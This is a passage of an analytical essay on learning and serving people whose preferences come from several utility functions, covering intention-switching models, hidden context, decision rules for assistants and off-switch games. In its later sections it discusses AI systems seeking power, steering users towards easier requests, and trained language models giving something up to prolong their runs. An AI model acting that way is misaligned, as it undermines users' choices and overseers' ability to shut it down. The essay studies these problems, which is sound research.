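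They then applied it to ten thirsty mice that had spent seven hours in a dark maze, where water was available at one spot at most every 90 seconds. The researchers set the number of intentions at three, partly because the fit improved little beyond that and partly to match an earlier study. They named the intentions water, home and explore, and the method predicted the mice's moves better than the rival methods they tested. They also added a penalty for frequent switching, which they used in none of their other experiments, so the long, orderly stretches of each intention come partly from that penalty.

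Intentions that take turns aren't necessarily subagents. A mouse with a single utility function would also leave the water after drinking, since no more would come for a while. In Sheng and colleagues' third experiment, the method found four intentions in recordings of people steering robot arms: approach, grasp, carry and idle. The first three are steps in moving an object, so they aren't evidence of conflict between parts of a person.

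A different kind of model also fits the behaviour of the same mice. According to Sheng and colleagues, an earlier method that treats the reward as a smoothly changing mixture found the same three modes of behaviour in this maze. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also uses a reward whose weights vary over time. In these models, every concern can influence every step, and only the concerns' relative weights change.

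With people, it becomes hard to tell an intention from noise. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in a game about contributing to a shared fund. Each player keeps some money and gives the rest to the fund, which grows and is divided equally among the group, so giving helps the group but costs the giver. The researchers grouped players whose contributions rose and fell in similar ways, then modelled each group as switching between a cooperative and a selfish intention. They classed 21.4% of the players as "Switchers", who often reversed their intention.

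Earlier studies of such games put 16% to 32% of players in a category such as "confused" or "other". Hausladen and colleagues argue that a group this large deserves an explanation. Their explanation is useful if it predicts that a Switcher who stops contributing will soon start again, since other players would then benefit from being patient. But someone who didn't understand the game, or was trying things out, might also go back and forth without having a cooperative self for the others to wait for.

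### Context that the data leave out

Developers train language models on people's comparisons, usually without a record of what each person had in mind. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a comparison but that the learner can't see. It may be who made the comparison, which objective they applied or what mood they were in. A subagent temporarily in control would also be hidden context.

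The standard method gives each option *a* a score u(a) and assumes that people pick *a* over *b* with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when hidden context affects the answers, and the data cover all pairs equally, the learned scores rank options by *Borda count*, which is an option's average chance of beating each of the others. Borda count is a well-known voting rule, so the learner in effect combines the contexts' preferences by vote, though no one chose that rule.

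The outcome can depend on which options are in the data. Suppose the person thinks of the first concern 60% of the time and the second concern 40% of the time. Pepperoni always beats mushroom and beats anchovy 40% of the time, so its average is 70%. Anchovy beats each of the others 60% of the time, so pepperoni comes first. If the data also include an undercooked anchovy pizza that scores 2.5 on the first concern and 0.5 on the second, anchovy always beats it, and pepperoni beats it only 40% of the time. The averages become 73% for anchovy and 60% for pepperoni, so anchovy comes first, although the person's feelings about the two haven't changed.

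Comparisons also hide how much is at stake in each context. Suppose the part of a person in control 80% of the time prefers A to B by 1 point, and the part in control the rest of the time prefers B to A. If the second part prefers B by 10 points, B is better on average by 1.2 points. If it prefers B by only 2 points, A is better on average by 0.4. The person picks A 80% of the time in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average utility from such data, however many comparisons it has.

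Their own method learns a range of scores for each option, which at least shows where hidden context matters. They tested it on comparisons between chatbot answers, half of which people had judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They measured how much of the variation in scores the answers themselves accounted for, as opposed to hidden context. In one version of the method, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone, but only 0.53 when they mixed the two without labels, which indicated that the mixed data lacked relevant context.

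However, the method can't identify what was missing. If a person thinks of each pizza concern half the time, the method could fit their answers almost perfectly by giving mushroom a narrow range of scores, pepperoni a slightly higher narrow range, and anchovy a very wide one. The same ranges would also be right for someone with a single, settled taste in pizza and a craving for anchovies that comes and goes.

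### Evidence beyond a record of choices

Asking people is the easiest way to get more evidence. Maud can say whether she wants the extra sleep or regards it as a failure, which her behaviour left open. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that such answers aren't stable. People's judgments about their own values can vary with the order of the questions, and in one experiment some participants changed their minds about which of two choices was rational after hearing an argument. Self-report is still useful if the learner treats it as evidence that can be wrong.

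Response times might show conflict that isn't visible in the final choice. A learner could compare two decisions that a person makes equally reliably. In the first, two concerns slightly favour the same option, and in the second, they strongly favour different options. If the second decision takes longer, the person may be valuing the options in two separate ways before deciding. But the delay could also come just from adding up large considerations on both sides, and it wouldn't show whether either concern has a veto.

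A learner can infer more from choices when it knows which subagent is likely to be in control. It could ask Maud about her alarm in the evening and again at six in the morning, or watch a mouse before and after it drinks. It could also see whether Maud will pay in the evening for an alarm clock she can't reach from bed. Someone who just enjoys lying in has no reason to pay for that. Paying would show that Maud's evening and morning choices conflict, but not whether she is restraining a rival subagent or correcting a bad planner.

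The learner could distinguish a goal from a habit by changing the surroundings. If researchers block a mouse's usual route to the water, a reward function for water should predict that the mouse will take a detour, while a habit would send it to the blocked passage.

A learner with brain data could in principle infer more, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result assumes that the learner sees only behaviour. Two brains might produce the same choices by different processes, and a scan might show which process a person uses. Wentworth conjectures in *Why Subagents?* that a full scan would reveal several optimizers.

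Even with a perfect scan of the brain's wiring, a researcher would still have to decide how persistent and flexible a circuit must be to count as a member of the coalition rather than a reflex or a habit. One reader of the essay remarked that subagents are "agents" only insofar as it makes sense to treat parts of a person as having intentions.

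## How should an assistant act for a person with several utility functions?

Suppose a value learner has recovered both of a person's pizza concerns, and an assistant now has to order for that person. The two concerns conflict over anchovy, and the set of utility functions doesn't determine what the assistant should do about it. The assistant needs a further rule, and most such rules require information that the person's preferences don't contain.

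### Rules for choosing a pizza

A cautious assistant could follow the veto rule and make only changes that are improvements under every utility function. It would swap mushroom for pepperoni but never swap anchovy for anything, so someone who received an anchovy pizza by accident would keep it. If the person has no pizza yet, the assistant can rule out mushroom but still has to choose between pepperoni and anchovy.

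Another rule is to minimize the largest regret. A pizza's regret on a concern is how far its score falls below the best available score on that concern.

| | Regret on first concern | Regret on second concern | Largest regret | Largest regret if the first concern's scores triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With the original scores, the assistant orders pepperoni. If we triple the first concern's scores, it orders anchovy, even though the person's preferences haven't changed and no amount of data about those preferences could show which scale is right.

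The assistant could choose the scales itself, for example by giving the best pizza on each concern a 1 and the worst a 0. It would then order pepperoni, because its largest regret is 0.5 and anchovy's is 1. But with this method, adding a pizza that nobody would eat can change what the assistant orders. Suppose the menu also has a spoiled pizza that scores 1 on the first concern and −7 on the second. The second concern now has a range of 10 points, so the 2-point difference between pepperoni and anchovy shrinks to 0.2, and the assistant orders anchovy.

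Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, finds the same "exchange rate problem" in attempts to combine ethical objectives. Someone might give a population's total and average wellbeing weights that seem sensible today. If technology then allowed a much larger population, the total could grow so much that the average no longer mattered. He argues that more elaborate methods, such as an imaginary parliament in which ethical theories vote, also have a version of this problem.

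Nash bargaining avoids the problem of scales but needs a starting point for measuring each concern's gain. If the person would otherwise eat nothing, which scores 0 on both concerns, pepperoni wins with a product of 6 to anchovy's 3. If they would otherwise eat leftovers that score 1.6 and 0, anchovy wins with 1.4 × 1 = 1.4 to pepperoni's 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. An assistant will often know what the person would do without its help, so the starting point may be easier to find than a scale.

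But Nash bargaining also depends on how many concerns there are. Suppose the learner adds a third function, the average of the other two, which doesn't change the preferences. The leftovers score 0.8 on it, so pepperoni gains 1.7 and anchovy gains 1.2. The products become 2.04 and 1.68, and the assistant orders pepperoni after all.

Under a priority rule, the assistant follows one concern and consults the other only to break ties. If the first concern has priority, it orders anchovy. This rule needs neither scales nor a starting point, but nothing in the person's preferences justifies the priority. Benavoli and colleagues recommend such a rule for a special case, a command to shut down. If an assistant merely adds a bonus for obeying to the value of its work, enough unfinished tasks will outweigh the bonus, which cannot happen under a priority rule. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that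 vaguer commands are harder to treat this way. An assistant that gave absolute priority to "do not kill" might refuse to drive, since every trip carries some risk of killing someone.

Finally, the assistant could give each utility function a fixed weight. This would complete the person's preferences on their behalf. With equal weights, the assistant would swap mushroom for anchovy. Subagents might agree on weights by contract, as *Why Not Subagents?* proposes, but here the assistant or its designer would impose them.

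One such swap does the person no harm by their own preferences. The objection is stronger when the assistant pushes the same way every time or the choice is important. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that steers people who haven't formed a preference between careers into the ones its programming ranks highest.

Choosing at random would remove the constant push, but few people would want an assistant to choose their career that way. Separate random choices can also add up to a plan that is worse on every concern, as with the pizza plans for Monday and Tuesday. Eckersley lists random choice among several responses for a system that can't rank its options. The system could also do nothing, ask for human supervision, look for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good or do research to break the tie. He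 considers none of these responses ideal.

### Acting, waiting or asking

Benavoli and colleagues study when an assistant should ask. They build on *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), in which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot can have a reason to let a person switch it off if it is uncertain what the person wants and the person is somewhat rational. Benavoli and colleagues first published their version in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) and later extended it.

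In one of their examples, an employee of an online shop plans to refund a customer at once. An assistant that has seen some of her earlier preferences may have a better idea, such as asking the customer to return the product first. The assistant can carry out its idea, do nothing, or defer to her. If it defers, she either approves the idea or switches the assistant off and keeps to her plan. The assistant's payoff is the value of the result to her.

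The table gives their Propositions 1 and 5. A move is *dominated* here if another move does at least as well on every function and better on at least one. Two of the claims about several functions need qualification.

| The person | The assistant | If the person has one function | If the person has several functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | Is certain of her utilities | Deferring ties with the best move | Deferring is never dominated |
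| Sometimes errs | Is certain of her utilities | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is always dominated |
| Never errs | Is uncertain | Deferring is always optimal | Deferring is never dominated |
| Sometimes errs | Is uncertain | It depends on the numbers | It depends on the case |

Suppose first that the employee has only one utility function, and the assistant thinks its idea is equally likely to gain her 3 points or lose her 2. Acting is worth 0.5 on average and doing nothing is worth 0. If she never errs, deferring to her is worth 1.5, because she will approve the idea only when it helps. If she gets 16% of such decisions wrong, deferring is still worth 1.1. Acting is better than deferring only when she gets more than 40% wrong.

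An assistant that is certain of a 3-point gain has nothing to learn by asking. It expects 3 points from acting and only 2.52 from deferring to someone who errs 16% of the time. An assistant that is certain but mistaken won't ask either. In 1,000 simulated games, an assistant that kept only its best guess about the person's utility function never deferred. Whether the assistant represented its uncertainty at all mattered much more than how it approximated that uncertainty.

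These results assume that asking loses no points, and that the person's mistakes and the assistant's uncertainty follow particular bell-shaped distributions that both the person and the assistant know. If asking loses points, an assistant with no uncertainty never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes. In the example above, an uncertain assistant should ask a person who makes no mistakes only if asking loses less than 1 point.

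When a person has preferential gaps, forcing them to choose makes their choices look noisy to an assistant that assumes they have a single utility function. If the assistant is certain of that function, it will never find it best to ask the person. To address this, Benavoli and colleagues let the person answer that the options are incomparable, and give the assistant a separate payoff for each of the person's utility functions. They assume that the person keeps the status quo unless the new option is better.

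Under Proposition 5, then, deferring to a person who never errs is never dominated, which is much weaker than being best. Suppose the person has a mushroom pizza, and the assistant knows both concerns and is considering swapping it for anchovy. If it defers, the person keeps the mushroom, which scores 1 and 2. If it swaps without asking, they get anchovy, which scores 3 and 1. Neither result dominates the other, so the assistant may ask, but the proposition gives it no reason to. Benavoli and colleagues say that an assistant in this position remains undecided and takes no action. That is sensible, but it is an additional rule, much like the veto rule's instruction to keep what one has.

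The claim about an uncertain assistant and a person who never errs also seems to fail when the payoffs are averages. The published proof applies the argument for one function to each function separately. A person who never errs always picks the option with the higher utility when there is one function, but when there are two, there may be no option that is best on both.

Suppose the assistant's idea will change the person's two utilities by either +10 and −1 or −1 and +10, and the assistant thinks these cases equally likely. The person would keep the status quo in either case, because one utility would fall, so deferring to the person is worth 0 on both functions. Acting has an expected value of 4.5 on both, so it dominates deferring, although it would not do so in either case taken separately.

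The example resembles Lederman's Hard Game, except that the uncertainty is about what the person wants instead of a coin flip. An assistant that maximizes these averages would act without asking, even though it is certain that the person would decline. The averages also depend on scales that the preferences don't fix. If we multiply the first function by 20 in the second case only, its change there becomes −20, and acting lowers that function by 5 on average. A designer could forbid the assistant to act when it is certain that the person would say no.

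A similar flaw affects the claim that deferring is *always* dominated when the assistant is certain and the person sometimes errs. If a careless person is equally likely to keep mushroom or accept anchovy, deferring has expected scores of 2 and 1.5 on the two concerns, and neither pizza scores at least that well on both. The claim holds when one option beats the other on every function, or if the assistant rejects any move that doesn't rank first on at least one function.

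The model also leaves out a good reason to ask, which is that the question may lead the person to think it over, find out more or form a preference. In the game, a person with a gap in their preferences keeps the status quo, so asking has the same result as doing nothing. Asking is more useful in life than it is in the game, but only if the assistant doesn't ask so often that people approve everything without reading it.

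According to Benavoli and colleagues, Garber and co-authors showed that the guarantees can break down if the assistant and the person have different beliefs about the world. Benavoli and colleagues accept the point and suggest treating the two as a coalition, which they leave for future work.

### Should a powerful system have a single objective?

Eckersley argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not rank every outcome. His examples include autonomous weapons and software that allocates doctors' time. The argument relies on impossibility theorems from population ethics, which compares populations that differ in size and wellbeing. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved a simple one from four conditions, which roughly imply the following:

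1. Some equal population of very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.
2. Making those happy people slightly happier, and adding many people whose lives are barely worth living, does not make things worse.
3. If enough people are added, it is at least as good for everyone to have the same wellbeing, at a level just above that of the added people.
4. It is better still to raise everyone in that equal population slightly, to a level that is still barely worth living.

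Steps 2 to 4 imply that the last population is better than the first, but step 1 implies that it is not. So no complete and transitive ranking can satisfy all four conditions.

A ranking with gaps can avoid the contradiction by leaving some of these comparisons open. Eckersley proves that it must leave at least two open, because if only one were open, transitivity and the other three comparisons would settle it the wrong way. A set of utility functions can do this if different functions violate different conditions.

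He also considers a system that assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the conditions' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1, and at least one of those probabilities is 1/4 or more. Such a system could act when one option's probability of being best exceeds the runner-up's by a set margin, and otherwise ask a person.

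One reply is to accept an unwelcome conclusion, as some philosophers do when they grant that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such an answer into a system while there is so little agreement. This disagreement is a good reason not to be certain of any one ranking, but a weaker reason to think that no correct ranking exists. His second proposal allows that one does.

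Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. The second conjecture is doubtful for an agent with a set of utility functions, because money and power help with most goals. If more power raises the expected score on every function, seeking it is better according to all of them. To prevent this, at least one function would have to assign enough value to other people's control over their own lives.

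### Preferences, norms and approximations

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to preferences as the target of alignment even when the learner correctly represents the gaps in them. A preference shows that someone ranks one option above another, but not why. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by separate values, then weighs those values against each other as far as they can in that context, and then decides. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. An assistant that knew only that the person couldn't rank these options would not know what information or advice would help.

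They propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, which everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant, which isn't the same as satisfying its user's preferences as fully as possible. For example, when the utility functions don't settle which country to choose, a standard could require the assistant to explain the choice and leave the decision to the user. But standards can also conflict. An assistant may have to weigh respect for a user's independence against concern for the user's safety, and people may disagree about how. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge the challenge to preference satisfaction and say they don't fully endorse that goal, but they leave the philosophical question aside.

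Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that a single reward function has advantages. A complete list of someone's comparisons would be enormous and offer little guidance in new situations, while a utility function can be compact. They think people are typically willing to trade off their values within a particular task, so a single function can work for that task even if no function covers the person's whole life.

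Some evidence supports using one utility function as an approximation in narrow, low-stakes tasks. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants rarely reported gaps in their preferences between simple gambles, so a learner that ignores gaps may rarely make mistakes in choices like these. The harm from a mistake is usually small, because a weighted sum that counts every concern never picks an option when the person prefers another available one. When ordering pizza, for example, most people would rather have an assistant that sometimes picks the wrong one of two acceptable pizzas than one that asks about every topping.

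However, an assistant that works across many tasks can't simply use a separate reward function for each. If it adds up the rewards, it has a reason to steer its user towards tasks that earn more, for instance by persuading them to make easier requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the assistant complete preferences only between courses of events in which the same tasks arise at the same times, and gaps between all others. This generalizes Thornley's proposal for shutdown. They say it remains unclear how to build such preferences into large systems. In the later experiments by Cullen and colleagues, language models trained to have gaps between run lengths still often gave something up to make a longer run more likely, so training an assistant not to steer its user may be just as difficult.
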